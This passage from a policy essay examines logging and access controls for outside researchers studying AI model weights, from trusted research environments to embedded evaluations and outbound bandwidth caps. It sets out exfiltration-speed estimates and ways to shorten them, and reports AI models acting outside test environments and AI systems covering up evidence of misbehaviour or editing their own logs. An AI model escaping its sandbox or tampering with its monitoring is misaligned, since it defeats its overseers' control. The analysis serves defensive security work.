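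With sealed video, the system records every session but encrypts the video, and a reviewer can open it only after an alert or a complaint. A second person, such as a privacy officer, could hold the key and release only the relevant minutes. In the earlier example based on ONS's user numbers, reviewers would open ten minutes of video for each alert and see nothing from almost 99% of sessions.

UC's policy makes a similar distinction for communications. Automated security scanning doesn't count as access without consent, while closer inspection by a person faces stricter limits. Sealed video is useful only if the alerts catch misuse, so the operator would still need to open a small random sample and should tell researchers about this sampling.

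Short retention limits how much anyone can misuse or leak. The University of Cambridge's *What is EDR?* describes a Trellix installation that keeps event logs for 30 days, while UC's contractor keeps alert data for 13 months. Only designated security staff can read the Cambridge logs. A TRE could delete video after 30 days but keep the much less revealing access log for several years, since research leaks can come to light much later. This would also satisfy the EU's minimum retention period. The TRE would have to keep the video for any case already under investigation.

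The Cambridge system also logs everything its security staff do on the EDR server. It keeps this log for six months, longer than the data the log protects, so an auditor could still find out who had searched a professor's records after those records were gone. For this to work, someone outside the security team has to read the log. A TRE could also tell Berg who opened her recording and why. If early notice would allow her to destroy evidence, the TRE could wait until any investigation is over.

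## Session logging and outside research on model weights

An AI developer that lets outsiders study its models has much the same problem as a hospital that lets researchers analyse its patients' records. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some safety research requires white-box access, which means access to the weights and the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) as well as its answers. The developer wants researchers to examine all this without taking a copy away, which a trusted research environment (TRE) is designed to allow. So far, though, developers have mostly given outsiders access through a desk and a company laptop, and they have published very little about logging.

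### Who has had access, and by what route

Many outside evaluators get little beyond the model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often have limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

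OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a more generous form of access. Testers received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and models with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's unedited reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has had similar access. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the institute had tested prototypes of Anthropic's safeguards and seen the scores from its safety classifiers. Testers can do all of this by sending prompts over the internet, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

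Some reviewers work mainly from documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

In 2026, developers began to let evaluators into their buildings. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test how the company monitors its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both could see internal code and documentation, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the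 premises". Earlier that July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment.

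Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions architecture only as something Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains the difference. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify that. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only group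 in the highest.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's staff are due to start six weeks on site in early December, with access to a few models and their raw reasoning.

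These arrangements give evaluators deep access in some ways, but it is unclear how many are white-box, meaning that they include access to the model's internals. An evaluator who queries a secret checkpoint still sends prompts and reads answers. The clearest exception is Goodfire, whose researchers are to analyse the internals of models with their own software, according to OpenAI's announcement as reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR has argued that outside researchers running experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

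Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of its pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like".

### What developers record about evaluators

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the devices, pays for the computing and may request redactions. Transluce can take disputes over access to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms don't cover what OpenAI records while Transluce's staff use its devices, who reads those records or when OpenAI deletes them. Press accounts of METR's arrangement with Anthropic don't cover this either.

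An evaluator on a company laptop should probably assume that the company can record whatever it records about its own employees. That may be reasonable, but it gives the evaluator even less information than SecureLab's login notice does.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked developers whether they log and retain outside evaluators' interactions with a model before its release, and one answer option was that they keep neither inputs nor outputs. OpenAI has offered outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". Developers can evidently give up some records when an evaluator has a good reason to object.

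Working on site provides some of the protection that session recording provides in a TRE. A colleague sitting nearby might notice a phone pointed at the screen, and researchers can't take an on-site device away to search it at leisure. But very few people can take part. OpenAI's most closely supervised visitors came one or two at a time, and the Hugging Face investigators had six days. With remote access, dozens of academic groups could each spend months on a model if the developer trusted the controls.

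### HathiTrust's enclave for books under copyright

HathiTrust, a partnership of academic libraries, already lets outsiders compute on a large body of content that it can't let them copy. Its collection contains over 16 million digitised volumes, more than 60% of them still in copyright. *Safe Open Science for Restricted Data* (Plale, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) describes its research enclave at the time. Researchers could count words, trace styles or extract place names from the books, but could not read substantial portions of a copyrighted one. HathiTrust calls this "nonconsumptive research".

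Each researcher gets a capsule, a virtual machine with a remote desktop and two modes. In maintenance mode, the capsule can connect to the internet, so researchers can install whatever software they like, but it can't open the protected books. In secure mode, it can open the books but has no internet connection, and researchers can't copy anything to their own computers. To export results, they save them to a special drive and wait for HathiTrust to review them. The files must be readable by a person, such as plain text or a table.

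The capsule's logging is light compared with OSSDIP's. The capsule passes the researcher's identity to the server that stores the books, so auditing tools can trace suspicious activity to a person. Researchers also accept that staff may review what they do in the capsule. Plale and colleagues call this approach "trust, but verify". They do not mention screen video.

HathiTrust presumes in its threat model (its list of assumptions about what could go wrong) that researchers act in good faith but may install malicious software by accident. It therefore treats the capsule as unsafe and puts the controls on the machines around it. Where software can't enforce a rule without getting in the way, HathiTrust relies on researchers to follow it. Nothing technical stops a researcher in secure mode from reading a novel on the screen, so HathiTrust limits who gets a capsule, verifies their identity and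 has them sign an agreement. Plale and colleagues also acknowledge that the command-line connection available in maintenance mode could leak data, a risk HathiTrust addresses through the same agreement and a profile of each researcher.

This allowed 160 researchers to work in 181 capsules, far more people than any AI developer has let near its unreleased models.

The two modes would suit research on weights well. People who study model internals write their own tools and change them often, and they could install these while the weights were inaccessible. The assumption of good faith would transfer much less well. It is safer with books, because a dishonest researcher who copies out one novel does limited harm, and few foreign governments would run an operation to get it.

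File-access logs would also be less informative for model weights than for books. Most HathiTrust projects analyse at most a few thousand texts, so a request for a million books would stand out. But a program normally loads the entire weight file just to run the model, so a log entry showing a full read would look the same in ordinary use as in a theft. To tell the two apart, the log would have to record which program read the file and where the contents went next.

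### Remote access to a model's internals

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see inside models (white-box access), and that developers can limit leaks by combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. One technical option is an interface that lets auditors run white-box methods on a model without direct access to its weights.

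The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already works this way for models whose weights are public. It keeps large models on its own servers. A researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it and returns the requested values. The service is evidence that scientists can do this kind of research remotely. But theft isn't a concern when anyone can download the same weights, so the service hasn't tested whether the method would protect a secret model.

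Such an interface would give the developer of a secret model an exact, searchable record of every experiment, as OpenSAFELY's code submission does. The researcher would never open the weight file. If the developer limited what each experiment could return, for example to a chart, a few summary figures or a short list of values, much of the control over outputs would take place before any results left the system.

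As with OpenSAFELY, researchers mainly lose the freedom to look around and notice something odd. Some methods also need millions of activation values at once. The developer could store these on its own server and let the researcher analyse them there, much as OpenSAFELY lets later jobs use a patient table that nobody can open.

### How long a theft would take

One big security advantage of model weights over patient records is that their larger size makes them slower to steal. The time needed to move a file out is its size divided by the outbound rate. This table compares the times for four things a thief might want, at two rates.

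| What leaves | Size | At 10 kilobytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 3.2 years | 11.6 days |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 3.9 gigabytes | 4.5 days | 65 minutes |
| Table of about 2,000 patients | 100 kilobytes | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Steering vector | 16 kilobytes | 1.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. A common type leaves a large grid of *d* × *k* weights unchanged and adds two thin grids, *d* × *r* and *r* × *k*, with *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in total. As an illustration, if *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, or 1 for every 256 of the roughly 67 million weights in the original grid. If every part of a 1-terabyte model had this shape, the whole adapter would take up 3.9 gigabytes. A steering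 vector is smaller still. It is a single list of numbers that someone can add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction, and in this example it has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each.

A cap on outbound data gives reviewers time to react. With a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, a thief who started just after a weekly review would have 6 gigabytes by the next one, or 0.6% of a set of weights about 1 terabyte in size. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, the thief would have 605 gigabytes, or about 60%. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, for essentially this reason.

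The theft could take much less than the calculated 3.2 years. Weights can often be stored less precisely, with some loss of quality. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and reduce the time to nine and a half months. A cap on each user is also much weaker than a cap on the whole system, because a hundred accounts sending 10 kilobytes a second each could send the full-size file in 11.6 days.

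Ordinary remote desktop traffic is also a problem, because moving screen images often need much more than 10 kilobytes a second. A developer that wanted a cap this low would have to offer a text interface or accept submitted code. If it offered a remote desktop, it would need to ensure that the connection could carry only the picture. Copying the file by photographing the screen would take 200 million photographs, at 5,000 characters per photograph and one byte of weights per character.

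### Three ways a session could do harm

If someone were stealing the weights, a network log would show a large or unusually steady flow of data out of the system. Whether the developer would notice in time depends almost entirely on the cap on outgoing data. METR escalates any alert on its own systems left unresolved for 12 hours, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). If a developer took 12 hours to react, a thief would have 0.04% of the weights at the lower rate and 4.3% at the higher one, and a fragment is usually far less useful than a working model.

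The necessary preventive controls are a cap on total outbound data, enforced outside any machine the researcher can alter, and an interface that never gives the researcher's programs the weights file. The session log is a useful backup when both are in place.

Volume alerts, like the one at All of Us, suit large files but could miss small ones. An adapter might be mistaken for an ordinary results file, and a steering vector would go unnoticed among the day's error messages. The log would show that a researcher had made an adapter and exported a file, but at 1 megabyte a second the transfer would finish in about an hour.

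Output checks are the main preventive control here. They are harder to do than at a statistical office, because a checker looking at a column of 8,192 numbers can't tell a harmless measurement from a steering vector. HathiTrust's rule that a person must be able to read every export wouldn't help, since the checker could read the numbers without knowing what they represent. A developer could instead refuse to release adapters and long lists of activation values, and let researchers use them only on its server.

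The harm from a stolen adapter is also limited, because it is of little use without the model it was made for. A thief would also need the weights, or a service that accepts customers' adapters. Commercial secrets may be worth more. A description of a model's architecture could fit on one page, and an evaluator could memorise it without creating any suspicious log entry. Only withholding the description fully prevents this, which helps explain why Anthropic doesn't share the architecture with METR's staff, despite giving them broad access to its systems. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, presumably to stop an evaluator going straight to a rival.

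A researcher with white-box access may be able to switch off a model's safeguards during a session and then ask it for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The researcher could remember the answers without exporting anything. A log of prompts and answers would capture the whole exchange, which is better evidence of intent than any trusted research environment gets from recording a researcher as she scrolls through a table. But evaluators are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so the log of an honest test for weapons knowledge could be identical, for the first hour, to the log of someone collecting that knowledge.

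The evaluator sees the model's answer within seconds, so reviewing the session later can't prevent the disclosure. The developer can reduce the risk beforehand by vetting evaluators, agreeing on the dangerous topics each one will test, and restoring the safeguards for everything else. A second program could hold back the most harmful answers until a person has looked at them.

The model may also do the harm itself. OpenAI reported two cases in which models acted outside the intended environment during cyber tests by outside organisations, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*. The company is revising its rules on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber testing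 of unreleased models after its own incidents, then imposed new requirements on the outside organisations. Here the researcher may have done nothing dishonest, so vetting wouldn't help. The model needs to be cut off from outside networks and real passwords, and the system should stop it automatically if it tries to reach them.

### The case that these controls are enough

A developer already trusts its employees with more access than a remote researcher would need. If 300 employees can reach the weights, giving six evaluators the same access increases the number of potential thieves by 2%. A remote interface that never exposes the file adds much less risk. Employees also have colleagues and keys, and years to learn the system's weaknesses. On this view, a developer that considers its weights safe from its own staff can't easily claim that a vetted academic with a capped connection is too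 great a risk.

Capping the transfer speed also makes ordinary log review much more effective. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would have to get through about 165 weekly reviews. If each review has only a 5% chance of noticing the leak, independently of the others, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.95^165, or about 1 in 4,700. At 1 megabyte a second, with the same chance of detection per review, the theft would be over after one or two reviews, and the thief would escape at least 90% of the time.

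Vetted researchers also have a lot to lose, because an evaluator caught stealing would lose their career and their organisation would probably lose access to every developer. There would be few enough researchers for staff to know them all, unlike the 22,000 who have used UK Biobank. Most research on model internals ends in charts and a page of numbers, so honest users would rarely come near the export limits, and a request for a large export would be unusual enough for someone to ask about it.

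This argument is persuasive for a careless researcher, and for a dishonest one who acts alone and wants the full weights. It is less persuasive for small exports, where the cap gives no extra time.

### The case that they are not

As with patient data, nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The developer can fire people, sue them and change every password, but the thief can still run the model and remove its safeguards. The stolen model might also help with further attacks. Because a single theft can't be undone, a control that works 99% of the time may not be good enough.

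Deterrence depends on being able to punish someone. A researcher working for a foreign intelligence service may be out of reach by the time anyone reads the log, and the service might readily accept the loss of that researcher's career. A state could also break into an honest researcher's computer and use the session without their knowledge. The log would then show the wrong person's name, as it would for two of the UK Biobank exports. More capable intruders would bypass the researcher's interface and attack the machines that enforce the cap and store the log, so the cap and the log could fail at once.

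AI agents make timely review harder. If an agent running a researcher's experiments issues five commands a second, it issues 18,000 an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each command would check 360 an hour, so keeping up with this one agent would take 50 people. Programs can do the first review, but they can be unreliable. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator added that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Most alerts would also be false, for the same base-rate reasons as in hospitals.

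The monitoring software can also have vulnerabilities. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's agents. Both uncovered several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. In October, METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. An agent that can edit its own session log is a more serious threat than the administrator whom OSSDIP's append-only storage was meant to stop.

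Both sides could accept a remote service that prevented researchers from accessing the weight file, capped total outbound data and stopped agents automatically. They would still disagree about state-backed attackers, even with more logging.

### RAND's security levels

A scale from RAND, an American research institute, makes the disagreement more precise. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

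| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Session logs, vetting and outbound caps contribute most clearly to SL3, the level at which insiders enter the threat model. An outside researcher with a remote session is a kind of insider, so a developer aiming for SL3 needs these controls whether or not it admits outsiders. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker may target the log itself, so protection has to come from hardware, network isolation, and keeping very few copies of the weights and very few ways to reach them. Each remote session adds another way to reach them. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 out of reach and expected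 that achieving it would take help from national security agencies.

The levels are advice and have no legal force of their own. The published accounts of the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to give a level for the systems the evaluators use, which makes the companies' caution hard to judge. A well-designed remote interface would probably not be the easiest way to steal weights protected at SL2, but it could weaken the protection of weights at SL4. A developer could publish the level it aims for and explain whether remote access would lower it, without giving attackers useful information.

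One sensible policy would be to let researchers study the internals of older or less capable models remotely, under a cap and with full logs, while keeping the most capable unreleased models on site. Much interpretability research, which tries to work out how models compute their answers, doesn't need the newest model, though assessing whether that model is safe requires access to it.

### Who should hold the logs

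The developer has the strongest claim to the logs because it owns the weights and has to respond if they start to leak. But a full record of an evaluator's session also contains the tests, and a developer that read it could train its next model to pass them. This could happen unintentionally if the logged prompts ended up in the training data. The developer would also learn the evaluator's findings weeks before publication, and could prepare its objections or restrict the evaluator's access.

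The logs could expose employees too. Under Apollo Research's arrangement, if an unapproved employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If OpenAI also had a recording of everything on the assessor's screen, an employee with a concern might reasonably decide to stay quiet.

The evaluator could hold the logs instead. METR already has many of the necessary controls in place for its own staff. Only the people working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, each unreleased model has an animal codename, and logs from most of METR's platforms go to a central system that checks for signs of unauthorised access. This arrangement protects the developer's secrets quite well, but the evaluator's logs can't be the only record, because the evaluator would control the evidence of its own conduct. It also gives attackers a second target. METR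 had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either.

A better arrangement would split the record into two logs. The developer would keep a live log of what it needs to stop a theft, such as how much data is leaving, where it is going, and which programs accessed the weight file. Prompts, code and screen video would go into a sealed log, like the sealed video suggested earlier for TREs, except that opening it would require two keys, one held by the evaluator and one by an independent third party. As each entry was made, the developer would receive a hash, a short code calculated from the entry that would no longer match if anyone changed the entry. If the key holders released entries after an alert, the developer could use the hashes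 to check that nobody had edited them.

Parts of this already exist for business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a product that lets customers keep the activity data used to detect misuse in their own storage, under their own encryption keys. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reports that OpenAI has previewed a system that checks for risky activity while supporting a policy of discarding the data immediately. Evaluators could ask for similar terms to keep their logs away from the developer. Immediate discarding would suit them less well, because nobody could reconstruct a session after an incident.

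Misuse during a session is the hardest case to handle with a sealed log, because the developer could no longer read prompts as they arrived. An automatic check would have to run before the log was sealed and send the developer only an alert. The evaluator and developer would need to agree in advance which dangerous topics were part of the test, or legitimate sessions would also trigger alerts.

The split also depends on the developer's honesty. The model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer could copy the prompts from the machines' memory before anyone sealed them. A contract could forbid this, and an auditor could inspect the system, but an evaluator on a company laptop can't verify alone that no copying took place. Saving the most important tests until last is a partial remedy, because the developer then learns them only after the model's answers are on record.
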